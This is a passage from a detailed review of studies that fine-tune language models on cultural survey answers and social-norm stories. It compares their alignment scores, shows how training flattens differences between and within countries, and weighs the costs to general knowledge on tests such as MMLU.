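Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers contain too little information about behaviour, since people often don't act in line with the attitudes they report. They therefore also tried training on a Wikipedia article about each culture and on the social norms and short stories in NormAd, which Sahu and colleagues used as a test.

A NormAd example contains a country, some background, a rule and a story. In a British one, Elena texts her friend Tom to ask whether it's a good time to visit, and when she arrives she asks if he needs her to leave by a certain time. The question is whether her behaviour is socially acceptable. The collection is small and uneven, with 239 examples for Arabic, 234 for Spanish, 35 for Turkish and 27 for Korean.

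The next table shows F1 and C-DIST for the three instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama F1 | Llama C-DIST | Gemma F1 | Gemma C-DIST | Qwen F1 | Qwen C-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00 | | 40.43 | | 49.13 | |
| WVS | 29.61 | 0.76 | 39.22 | 0.81 | 48.05 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 35.39 | 0.81 | 36.67 | 0.83 | 44.21 | 0.89 |
| NormAd | 38.42 | 0.85 | 37.10 | 0.79 | 48.31 | 0.91 |
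| WVS and Wikipedia | 31.19 | 0.78 | 37.25 | 0.80 | 46.00 | 0.90 |
| WVS and NormAd | 40.94 | 0.89 | 40.01 | 0.83 | 47.67 | 0.94 |
| All three | 38.21 | 0.76 | 37.90 | 0.73 | 44.13 | 0.86 |

(The WVS scores for Llama and Qwen differ slightly from those in the earlier table, because the paper gives two averages for each. Both are below the untrained score.)

For Llama, adding NormAd to the survey data raised F1 by 11.3 points. Better formatting explains little of this gain, because the share of unusable replies fell only from 10.82% to 8.91%. The survey data also helped, since the combination scored 2.5 points higher than NormAd alone.

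For the other two models, Gemma and Qwen, none of the six training sets raised F1 above the untrained score. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised C-DIST by 0.02 for each model, and adding Wikipedia lowered it slightly. Using all three sources never gave a higher C-DIST than the survey alone, although Adilazuarda and colleagues describe the improvement from narratives as consistent. WVS training also lowered both Llama models' average scores on a test of factual knowledge.

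Trained on survey data alone, Qwen had a good C-DIST of 0.92, but its F1 hardly changed from the untrained score. The C-DIST may be good only because the adapters changed the model too little to differ from one another.

Llama's rise in C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 is also partly of this kind. Adding NormAd to the training data raised the average for the other cultures' adapters from 0.72 to 0.81. The right adapter's advantage grew from 0.04 to 0.08, but about two thirds of the rise came from all the adapters moving closer to the best one. With NormAd, only the Spanish adapter was the best on its own culture. NormAd seems to have taught Llama some cultural differences, but mostly it made every adapter better at the task.

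This may be because NormAd resembles the tests. Deciding whether Elena behaved acceptably is much like deciding whether a post is offensive, and a model could get better at such judgements from stories about any country. CultureManager's training examples, which matched the test tasks even more closely, also beat survey data. Researchers could test how much the cultural content matters by training the Arabic adapter on Arabic survey answers and Greek stories. If it did as well on Arabic posts as the adapter trained with Arabic stories, the gain would come from practice at judging behaviour.

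Wikipedia's results may be weaker because of the same mismatch as in CultureLLM's retrieval baseline. The Spanish and Portuguese articles described Spain and Portugal rather than Latin America, and the English article described England rather than the United States.

### Do questionnaires predict people's choices?

The disappointing results could be due to the models, the tests or the survey data. Yao and colleagues examined the survey data by asking whether a person's questionnaire answers predict what that person thinks is right in a particular situation. Their dataset, Re³Culture (October 2026), comes from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each country.

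Participants first filled in two questionnaires, one on Schwartz's ten basic values and the other on Hofstede's dimensions. They then worked on concrete questions, and the dataset has more than 6,000 of these. One is whether neighbours should press people to set their air-conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. In another, a classmate offers useful exam notes but expects a favour in return. Most candidate questions came from real conversations with chatbots and from earlier datasets. GPT-5.2 removed those that were factual or unrealistic, and participants used only questions they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism.

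For each question, a participant did three things:

1. They chose the values that mattered for the decision and ranked them.
2. They wrote an answer based on that ranking.
3. They described answers that would be inappropriate.

They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected.

To compare the rankings with the questionnaire, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten values. In the air-conditioning case, one Singaporean ranked respect for people's freedom to choose first and adapting support to individual needs third. If GPT-5.4 assigns the first to self-direction and the third to benevolence, the prediction is correct when this person's questionnaire also ranks self-direction higher.

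Over all such pairs, the questionnaire predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A participant's own questionnaire predicted better than those of people with quite different values, so it contains some information, but it helped very little in predicting individual decisions.

Errors by GPT-5.4 could have hidden a stronger link. If its labels put a share $e$ of the pairs in random order, the accuracy on the remaining pairs would be

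$$a = 0.5 + \frac{0.03}{1-e}.$$

Even if half the pairs were random, $a$ would be only 0.56, so labelling errors of this kind can't explain most of the weakness.

A better explanation is that people's priorities depend on the subject. Conformity had a higher average weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 versus 0.153), but a lower one in questions about personal life choices (0.115 versus 0.361). A single ranking of the two would therefore be wrong for one of these subjects.

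This doesn't prove that survey training can't work, for several reasons:

- The questionnaire was not the WVS. Schwartz's items describe general priorities, whereas many WVS questions are more specific.
- The situations were deliberately hard. The filter kept questions on which several orders of priority were defensible, and general values probably predict ordinary decisions better.
- The test covered only the order of values that a participant had already picked. A questionnaire might be better at predicting which values someone picks in the first place.
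- It predicted individuals, and cultural training is about groups. Differences between individuals partly cancel out in an average, so a country's survey results could say more about its typical decisions than one person's questionnaire says about theirs.

### Six kinds of cultural training data

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model than most in this field, on six existing collections of cultural data. They trained a separate adapter for each country in each collection, 22 in all. The first collection, from the WVS, had 222 to 258 examples per country, each with the country's most common answer. The second was Durmus and colleagues' set of questions from the WVS and Pew surveys, again with the most common answer. The third and fourth were the data from CultureLLM and CulturePark.

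The other two collections consist of free text. In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) refined cultural questions and answers to make them more representative of a culture and more distinct from those of other cultures. They report that as few as 100 examples can align a model. *CARE* (2025) collected human judgements of replies to cultural questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and Yao and colleagues kept the replies rated at least 8.

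This set-up could have shown whether survey answers or written replies prepare a model better for concrete situations, but the paper shows the scores only in charts and gives no figures for the individual collections. Its written conclusion, which covers prompted and fine-tuned models together, is that asking them to answer as a member of the culture brought them closer to the human participants on Schwartz's questionnaire. Random subsets of the participants still matched the full group substantially better than the models did, though they have an advantage because their members also belong to that group.

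The comparison also isn't quite fair to surveys. Training on the most common answer discards the disagreement among respondents that Cao and colleagues' method preserves. The survey adapter for Singapore also had only 254 training examples, compared with 1,836 for the adapter trained on *CAReDiO*'s data.

Prompting commercial models to answer as a member of a culture brought them closer to the participants on Hofstede's questionnaire, but not consistently on the concrete questions. As with Masoud and colleagues' soft prompts, a better match on a questionnaire didn't guarantee better open-ended answers. Although this result concerns prompting and not training, survey-trained models also need to be tested on concrete questions, and the offensiveness tests are a poor substitute.

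### Survey answers or situated data?

The strongest argument for surveys is that they show how common an opinion is. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the WVS for its nationally representative samples, standard questions and broad range of topics. Teams ask the same questions of a random sample in each country, so a difference between Japanese and Korean answers probably reflects a real difference between the two populations.

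Re³Culture can't offer this. Commercial annotation firms recruited the participants, who had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, and Yao and colleagues don't claim that the participants represent national populations. Participants also chose their own questions and answered about nine each, so the Japanese and Korean answers are often about different situations. Even with random sampling, 150 people would give a standard error of 4.1 percentage points for an opinion that half the population holds, compared with 1.4 points for 1,200 people. Such data are also expensive, with the firms charging about $15 to $28.50 per hour of a participant's time.

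Because surveys have gaps, Czolgowski and Iyasele had to use Slovakia's answers in place of Poland's for their comparison with a Polish model. Yao and colleagues found that a stand-in country gave a less accurate estimate of a community's values than a small random sample of the community itself.

The argument for situated data is that a value doesn't determine what to do. Two people who both care about their parents may disagree about whether to move home to look after them. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) goes further, arguing that people create culture in their daily interactions, so no set of facts or demographic categories can fully capture it. It also describes culture as embodied knowledge, which is a problem for written stories as well as surveys.

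Situated data can also be misleading. One NormAd text says that in Egypt the young generally defer to the old by showing respect. It doesn't say how many Egyptians agree or who disagrees, and a model that learns it as a rule may apply it to everyone. Ratings of replies, another common source, often have little to do with values. When Yao and colleagues examined users' explanations for preferring some replies in conversations about values and controversial topics, 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values and 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

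Re³Culture asks people to rank their values, which gives a clearer signal. A language model judged 95.3% of the written answers consistent with their writers' ranked values. The figure fell to 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values, so the order carries some information, although most answers fit either ranking.

For an assistant, survey data seem best suited to showing how opinion divides within a country, and situated examples to showing how people apply their values to a decision. Llama's results with WVS and NormAd support combining the two, but Gemma's and Qwen's don't, so the benefit of combining them is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving a random sample of people in each country both the WVS questions and the same few dozen situations. They would then train one model on the survey answers, one on people's decisions in half of the situations, and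 one on both, and compare the models' answers with people's decisions in the other half. Running each model with another country's adapter would show how much of any gain was cultural.

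## Does the trained model keep the differences between and within cultures?

Training can bring a model closer to a country's typical answer and still remove the disagreement among people there, or the contrast with other countries. Flattening is the name for either loss. For answers on a numbered scale, the total spread splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid c)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c]),$$

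where $Y$ is an answer and $c$ is a country. One part is the disagreement within countries, and the other is how far the countries' averages lie apart. A model can lose one and keep the other.

### Why single-answer scores reward flattening

Suppose that 60% of a country's people choose answer 1, 30% choose 2 and 10% choose 3. A model that always gives answer 1 matches a randomly chosen respondent 60% of the time. A model that gives the three answers in the right proportions matches only

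$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 46\%.$$

The example also includes a second country, where the shares are reversed (10, 30 and 60%). The table compares four models. Its last column shows a diversity score, which is the average distance between an answer from one country and an answer from the other, as a percentage of the scale.

| What the model does | Variance within countries | Variance between countries | Match with a random respondent | Diversity score |
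|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right proportions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 46% | 58 |
| Gives each country's top answer | 0 | 1.00 | 60% | 100 |
| Gives both countries the average shares | 0.70 | 0 | 33.5% | 45.5 |
| Always gives answer 2 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 0 |

The model with the most matches shows no disagreement within either country and exaggerates the contrast between them. The model that treats both countries alike still gets a diversity score of 45.5, because its answers vary at random. So a low diversity score is a warning, but a high one doesn't show that a model has kept the real differences.

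### Six models and 14 countries

Zhang and colleagues applied this diversity score to six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used 31 WVS questions and 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, Tajikistan, Serbia and the United States, and trained each model on the answers of 20 people per country. They then tested each model with persona prompts based on 80 people per country and measured alignment by soft accuracy against those people's answers.

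The test used new respondents but the same questions as the training data. Morocco, for example, supplied 1,860 training examples, which is 20 people times 31 questions times three wordings. A model could therefore do well just by learning the usual answer to each of the 31 questions.

Alignment rose and diversity fell in every model. The alignment gains ranged from 1.7 points (Gemma-2) to 11.9 points (Mistral). The table also shows how many different options each model used per question and how often it gave the most common human answer.

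| Model | Diversity, before | After | Options used, before | After | Most common answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
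| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 | 40.2% | 54.8% |
| People | 37.9 | | 3.61 | | 50.0% | |

A second version of each model, trained without the American and Australian answers, scored between 0.5 and 10.6 on diversity and used at most 1.71 options per question. So those two countries' answers didn't cause the flattening.

Qwen2.5-7B gave almost everyone the same answer, with an average of 1.06 options used per question. Real countries do not agree that closely. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a rule with a separate answer for each country beat a single answer for all. The diversity scores are weaker evidence than the option counts. Zhang and colleagues infer from them that a trained model would give personas from different countries the same answer more than 90% of the time, but neighbouring answers on a four-option scale are only 33 points apart, so a score of 10 is possible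 even if 30% of the pairs differ.

### Do the models settle on the majority's answer?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the better alignment to the models anchoring to the majority. Their figures only partly support this. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 100% in the last column of the table, but the trained models score 48 to 58%. So the models narrowed to about one answer per question, though roughly half the time it was not the most common human answer.

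On the question of how often people attend religious services, most of the trained models concentrated on the most common answer among people (39%). But the version of Qwen3-4B without American and Australian answers mostly gave an option that only 6% of people had chosen.

Another exception is the question of how much people trust those of another nationality. Most people (53.8%) said "Trust somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models retreat to a cautious answer that lies close to most people's. If this were a way to score well, "Do not trust very much" would need a higher expected soft accuracy than "Trust somewhat". Of the other respondents, 26.9% chose "Do not trust very much" and 15.4% "Do not trust at all". If the remaining 3.9% trust completely, the expected scores are

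$$\text{"Do not trust very much"}: \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(0.039) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.538) + 0.269 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.154) = 0.743,$$

$$\text{"Trust somewhat"}: \quad \tfrac{2}{3}(0.039) + 0.538 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.269) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.154) = 0.795.$$

The majority answer wins however the other 46.2% are divided, because an answer that more than half of people choose is always the median. Hedging therefore doesn't explain the result. The training also gave the models no reason to hedge, since its loss treats a near miss like any other wrong answer.

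The selection of the training data may be a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose training respondents with varied answers, and across all the four-option questions each answer position was correct between 21% and 29% of the time. If this selection reduced the share of "Trust somewhat" answers, another answer could have become the most common one in training. Checking this would require the share of each answer to this question in the training data, but the paper reports only totals over many questions.

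The paper also warns that training harms minorities, and cites the worst-matched group of Nigerians as an example. Qwen2.5-7B's alignment with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. With the full training data, however, three of the six models improved on this group. All six got worse only when trained without the American and Australian answers.

### Lost knowledge or the way of choosing an answer?

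Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning can use only a narrow part of a model's internal representations (a low-rank bias), so the strongest cultural signals crowd out the weaker ones. To look for this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in the original set remained in it after training, and there were usually less than half as many newly active neurons as there were neurons in the original set.

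They say this isn't causal proof. The narrower activity could also result from flattening, since a model that treats all personas alike may well use the same neurons each time. To test the hypothesis, one would have to widen the part of the network that training can use and see whether diversity recovers.

A simpler cause is that Zhang and colleagues always took the models' most probable answer. Even a perfectly trained model that gave the three answers in the first example probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% would have answered 1 for everyone in that country. The human score of 37.9 includes disagreement between individuals, which this procedure removes from the models' answers. A fairer reference would replace each person's answer with the most common one in their country before calculating the human score.

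Reading the probabilities avoids the problem, and Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, did this for four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on individuals' answers to the WVS and two American surveys. Their measure is the chance that two answers to the same question, from the same demographic group, are identical. They divide the model's chance by the human one:

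$$R = \frac{\sum_k Q(k)^2}{\sum_k P(k)^2}.$$

For shares of 60, 30 and 10%, the chance that two people give the same answer is 46%, as calculated earlier. For a model that always gives answer 1, the chance that two answers match is 100%, so $R$ is 2.17. A model whose answers differ as often as people's do has an $R$ of 1.

Before training, three of the four models had a median $R$ between 1.6 and 2.9, and the problem was worst on the WVS. After about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Small training sets could do harm, though. Qwen3.5-2B started with about the right diversity, but its $R$ rose to 2.22 early in training on one American survey before recovering.

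Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two chances can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human distribution and the model's. A model that fits the shares closely therefore can't be badly flattened. The reverse isn't true, because a model could put 60% on the wrong answer and still have an $R$ of 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 24,324 examples, far more than 3,000, so their models' probabilities may contain much more disagreement than their answers do. Two other studies also suggest that fine-tuning needn't narrow the answers:

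- In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average variance of simulated answers to 22 questions was 0.06 without training and 0.09 with it, against 0.10 for people. The shape of the distributions was still wrong, since a statistical test found a difference from the human answers on at least 21 of the 22 questions after training.
- *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical models narrow people's answers as well. It attributes part of the problem to the task of predicting individuals from little information, which pulls any method towards the average.

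### Preference training is different

Sampling doesn't always bring the disagreement back. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* measured the ratio of the standard deviation of a model's answers within each country to that of people's answers. For Tulu 3 70B, the ratio was 0.64 before survey training and 0.50 after it. Sampling from the trained model's full probabilities instead of taking its top answer changed only 3.7% of its answers and raised the ratio to 0.51, because training had concentrated the probabilities too heavily on one answer.

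The training method can explain this. The model learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), as one version of CuMA did. In each pair, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was another person's different answer to the same question. Suppose again that people split 60, 30 and 10%, and that each rejected answer is drawn at random from the people who answered differently. Answer 1 is then preferred to answer 2 in $0.6 \times 0.3/0.4 = 45\%$ of the pairs, and answer 2 is preferred to answer 1 in $0.3 \times 0.6/0.7 = 26\%$, so the odds are 1.75 to 1.

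DPO doesn't aim for those odds directly. It multiplies the change in the model's log-odds by a constant, here 0.05, and fits the result to the logarithm of 1.75. The full change is therefore

$$\frac{\log 1.75}{0.05} = 11.2,$$

which multiplies the model's odds of giving answer 1 over answer 2 by about 70,000. One pass through the data at a low learning rate stops far short of this, but it pushes the model in that direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers would aim for odds of 2 to 1, the real ones. In line with this, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the ratio for Qwen 3.5 9B from 0.73 to 0.68, while DPO lowered it to 0.62.

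In the paper, reinforcement learning on Qwen with a reward meant to reflect the human distribution reduced the ratio even more, to 0.21. The reward was an answer's share among respondents divided by the share of the most common answer. For the same three shares, always giving answer 1, the most common, earns 1.00, while answering in the right proportions earns 0.77 on average.

Survey training also widened an existing gap between Western and other countries. The base model behind Tulu had too much spread in both groups, with similar ratios of 1.21 and 1.22. General instruction tuning cut the ratio to 0.81 in the five Western countries and 0.43 in the other seven, and survey training lowered these further to 0.76 and 0.33. The ratio for Nigeria was 0.11.

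Some of these low figures are compatible with good predictions. One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries, which was right 79% of the time. But Kenyans averaged 3.44, so anyone who used the model to study attitudes to domestic violence would wrongly conclude that every Kenyan thinks wife-beating is never justified. GPT-4o, without any survey training, also answered 1 every time.

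The paper estimates that the ratio would average 0.31 if a model predicted the mean answer for each persona, because the personas don't contain enough information to predict individuals. It takes Nigeria's 0.11 as a sign that the model ignored differences the personas did reveal. But a model that gives the most probable answer can fall below 0.31 without ignoring anything, if the same answer is the most probable for every persona. Stronger evidence comes from the sampling test, in which sampling raised the ratio only from 0.33 to 0.34 for the seven non-Western countries together.

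### Groups within a country

Young and old Mexicans, or employed and unemployed ones, also differ in their opinions. To see whether these differences survive training, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, repeated CultureLLM's method with German and with Mexican answers on six models of about 2 to 31 billion parameters. They tested the models on four WVS questions that were not in the training data, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents into groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and asked two things:

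- **Amount.** Are the groups as far apart in the model's answers as in the survey? The score is 1 if they are, and 0.5 if the typical distance is half or twice what it should be.
- **Structure.** Are the same pairs of groups far apart? The score is a rank correlation between the distances in the model and in the survey.

Training cut the median score for amount from 0.754 to 0.496 within Germany and from 0.616 to 0.421 within Mexico. The score for structure hardly changed, but it was low to begin with. Its median over all the models and questions was 0.06, so even models that varied their answers a lot mostly placed the differences between the wrong groups.

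Training on Mexican data still moved the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would count as a success if only the national average were tested. German training, however, moved sampled answers away from the German average. The results also varied a good deal between models. A combined score for accuracy, amount and structure rose in 18 of 48 comparisons within each country.

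This outcome isn't surprising, because CultureLLM's data contain one answer per question for each culture. The data don't show how older Mexicans differ from younger ones, and every example trains a model to give the same answer for both.

### Correcting one group at another's expense

Czolgowski and Iyasele divided Americans, Slovaks and Chinese people into 63 groups by sex, age and education. They trained models on specific groups and then tested them on the others with one question, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. The Chinese average is 2.8, with more than half of respondents answering 1, while the Slovak and American averages are 6.4 and 6.7.

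For each of two models, they picked the five groups that the model matched worst. These were all American for Bielik-11B and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B. They then trained a LoRA adapter on those groups' most common answers to WVS questions, leaving out every question about religion. The table shows the average change in normalised Wasserstein distance on the question about God, where a negative number is an improvement.

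| Groups tested | Bielik-11B, trained on Americans | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five trained groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Training moved Bielik's answers for Chinese people up the scale, away from their real answers, and the match got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups. This is partly why its five worst matches changed from Americans under 65 to mostly older Chinese people. The worst group after training, older Chinese men with little education, had a distance of 0.439, compared with 0.365 for the worst group before training.

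Figures from Czolgowski and Iyasele imply that Bielik's total error rose slightly, with the average distance over all 63 groups going from about 0.232 to 0.245, though the change in the untrained groups was not statistically significant.

Qwen got worse on four of its five target groups, although this result wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or that its earlier safety training made its answers hard to change. But Qwen already overstated how religious Chinese people are, and after training on Chinese answers, its replies for the worst-matched group moved further up the scale. Both adapters thus seem to have raised the models' answers regardless of country, so Bielik's improvement might come from a general shift towards higher numbers and not from anything it learned about Americans. Training Bielik on Chinese groups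 would be a simple way to check this.

These results all come from one question and five target groups per model. The question is also an extreme case, because China differs so much from the other two countries. On a question with similar answers everywhere, a shift that improved the match with Americans would probably improve the match with Chinese people too. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest adding a penalty to the training loss when the match with other groups gets worse. A mixture of adapters might also reduce this problem by letting different groups use different weights.

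### Does training on whole distributions avoid flattening?

When a model is trained to match the share of respondents in each country who gave each answer, as in Cao and colleagues' method, always giving the most common answer would raise its loss. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for erasing disagreement within a country, but differences between countries can still disappear. If a model can't tell two countries apart on a question, its loss is lowest when it predicts their average distribution for both. If 90% of one country and 10% of the other agree with a statement, it would predict 50% agreement in each, losing the difference between the countries even though both predictions still show disagreement.

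Cao and colleagues compared a model's predictions for different countries on the same question, using 1 − JSD. Before fine-tuning, the base version of Llama-3-8B predicted nearly the same distribution of answers for every country. Its predictions varied slightly more afterward. The instruction-tuned version's predictions varied more to begin with, and fine-tuning removed some of that variation. After fine-tuning, the two versions' predictions varied between countries by a similar amount, which was less than the variation in the real survey answers. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in charts.

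The instruction-tuned model may have lost variety without losing knowledge. Models of this kind tend to put most of their probability on one option, so if the favoured option changes from country to country, the predictions look very different even when the changes are wrong. In the wrong-country test, naming the right country helped this model more after training than before, so the differences that remained between its predictions were more accurate. Cao and colleagues also found no consistent relation between how varied a model's predictions were and how well they matched the survey.

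There is less evidence on whether distribution training preserves the differences between groups within a country. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, and it preserved the amount and structure of those differences better than CultureLLM's method did. But the two versions were trained on different data and covered different populations, so the loss function may not be the reason for the better result.

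## What does the training cost in knowledge, reasoning and safety?

Cultural training changes weights that a model also uses to do arithmetic, recall facts and refuse dangerous requests. The training loss covers only the cultural examples, so it doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at other tasks. When a model loses much of its earlier ability, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

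### Why an adapter limits forgetting but doesn't prevent it

Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $\Delta$ the change that training makes, and $L_{\text{old}}$ the model's average loss on other tasks. If the original training left the model near a minimum of $L_{\text{old}}$, the slope there is about zero, and

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

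where $H$ describes how steeply $L_{\text{old}}$ curves in each direction. A small change does little harm, and even a large one may be harmless if other tasks don't depend on the weights in that direction.

A low-rank adapter limits which input directions fine-tuning can affect. For an input $x$, the adapted layer computes $Wx + BAx$, so the adapter has no effect when $Ax = 0$. At rank 64, on a matrix with 4,096 columns, the adapter can affect the output along 64 independent input directions. A randomly chosen input would have, on average, 1.6% of its squared length in those directions. An operator can also switch the adapter off for a mathematics problem and get the original model back, which full fine-tuning doesn't allow.

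An adapter's rank limits how many directions its correction can use, but it doesn't limit how large the correction can be. The directions it learns are active during survey questions, and an exam question with four lettered options looks a lot like a survey question. An adapter that changes how the model starts its reply could affect almost every task.

### Little loss in one study, some in another

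*CultureLLM* reports that its fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models lost little of their general ability. Li and colleagues tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 100 questions from each of 21 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks. Scores held up on most of these tests and sometimes improved on BIG-Bench Hard, though the paper shows them only in a chart. With 100 questions, a task's score has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate loss on any one task.

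Li and colleagues suggest that cultural data and general reasoning may be related in some hidden way. A simpler explanation is that the training gives the model practice at choosing one answer, which many BIG-Bench Hard tasks also require.

*From Surveys to Narratives*, by Adilazuarda and colleagues, repeated CultureLLM's method on newer models and found that scores fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale of 0 to 100.

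| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.05 | 45.38 |
| Average of ten adapters, English survey data | 33.57 | 42.78 |
| Average of ten adapters, translated survey data | 33.62 | 41.61 |
| Lowest adapter, English data | 19.74 (Turkish) | 40.11 (Portuguese) |
| Highest adapter, English data | 48.67 (Bengali) | 46.05 (Greek) |

According to the paper's text, the instruction-tuned model improved, but the paper's table shows a fall of 2.6 points. Eight of that model's ten adapters scored lower than the model did before this training.

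The spread between the base model's adapters is much larger than the average loss, and it can't reflect differences in knowledge. All ten were trained on the same questions, with different answers. The Turkish adapter scored 29 points lower than the Bengali one, but Turkish opinions about parents and elections can hardly have removed that much more scientific knowledge than Bengali ones did. The Turkish adapter also scored below the roughly 25 expected from random guessing, so it probably favoured certain answer letters.

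Adilazuarda and colleagues also scored the adapters by the probabilities they gave to the possible answers. The Bengali adapter, which had the highest score of the ten on written replies (48.67), had the lowest by this method (22.53). The other nine scored between 28.4 and 32.5. The gap between the Bengali adapter and the others depends so much on the scoring method that it is weak evidence about forgetting.

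### Lost knowledge or unreadable answers?

The choice of training data affected MMLU scores more than survey training alone did. The next table shows F1 for the three instruction-tuned models. The other data sources are Wikipedia articles and NormAd's stories about social norms. The paper gives a score from before fine-tuning only for Llama.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
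|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.38 | | |
| WVS | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| NormAd | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 49.02 | 47.05 | 68.22 |
| WVS and NormAd | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

Llama's and Gemma's MMLU scores fall sharply after training on NormAd alone, but recover when survey answers are added. Reply format explains this better than lost knowledge does. Each survey pair ends with a line that starts with "Answer", the format the scoring program can read, while the NormAd examples end with an explanation of a story. The program could not read 72.3% of Llama's MMLU replies and 82.7% of Gemma's after training on NormAd alone, but it could read all of them when the training data included survey answers.

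A low score can therefore mean that the model no longer knows the answers or that it no longer gives them in the required form. Suppose that a share $u$ of the replies is readable and that a share $a$ of those is correct. If unreadable replies count as no answer, precision is $a$ and recall is $ua$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2ua}{1+u}.$$

For Llama after NormAd training, $u = 0.277$ and $F_1 = 0.196$, which gives $a = 0.45$. This equals the untrained model's score, so on this reading the model lost no knowledge.

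However, the code printed in the paper counts an unreadable reply as the answer "A". If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters and F1 is averaged over the letters, the same score implies that only about 30% of the readable replies were right, which is close to guessing. The published score could therefore reflect either intact or badly damaged knowledge. A caption also describes the rates of unreadable replies for NormAd as "purposely inflated" without explaining why.

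The gains also call for caution. Llama scored seven points higher after training on all three sources than before any training, although stories about events such as visiting a friend don't teach academic subjects such as chemistry. Adilazuarda and colleagues argue that these narratives offset the interference from survey data. The models may instead have become better at stating their choice. The program counted none of the untrained Llama's replies as unreadable, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the program accepts any reply that begins with a capital letter from A to D and would count "Because" as a "B".

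The CultureSPA team's tests suggest how much this set-up misses. They measured 67.61% on MMLU for the older Llama-3-8B, about 22 points more than Adilazuarda and colleagues found for the untrained Llama-3.1. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but they should be close for a model that answers every question. A more reliable check would compare the probabilities of the four answer letters, with the options in several orders.

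### Checks in the other studies

CultureSPA, which trains Llama-3-8B on its own answers for 18 countries, has the clearest results. The model's MMLU score hardly changed. Its GSM8K score fell by 1.4 points, about as much as chance could produce on 1,319 test problems, though it also fell in two other versions of the training. One of these used four times as much data and lost only 0.9 points. That version also scored slightly lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, while the standard version scored slightly higher.

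CuMA, the mixture of adapters, has a router that could in principle keep cultural adaptation from affecting mathematics. When users from different demographic groups asked the same question, the adapters chosen for them overlapped by 76.4% on GSM8K problems and 18.2% on WVS questions. Choosing two of the eight adapters at random would give an overlap of 25%, so the router clearly treats the two kinds of question differently. But the overlap doesn't measure how many problems the model solved.

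Liu and colleagues used mathematics only as a control in training. Their main experiments did not test whether cultural conversations change a model's mathematics.

| Study | Model | Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CultureLLM* | GPT-3.5 | BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K | Chart only | No loss on most tests |
| *From Surveys to Narratives* | Llama-3.1-8B, base | MMLU (F1) | 35.05 | 33.57 |
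| *From Surveys to Narratives* | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | MMLU (F1) | 45.38 | 42.78 |
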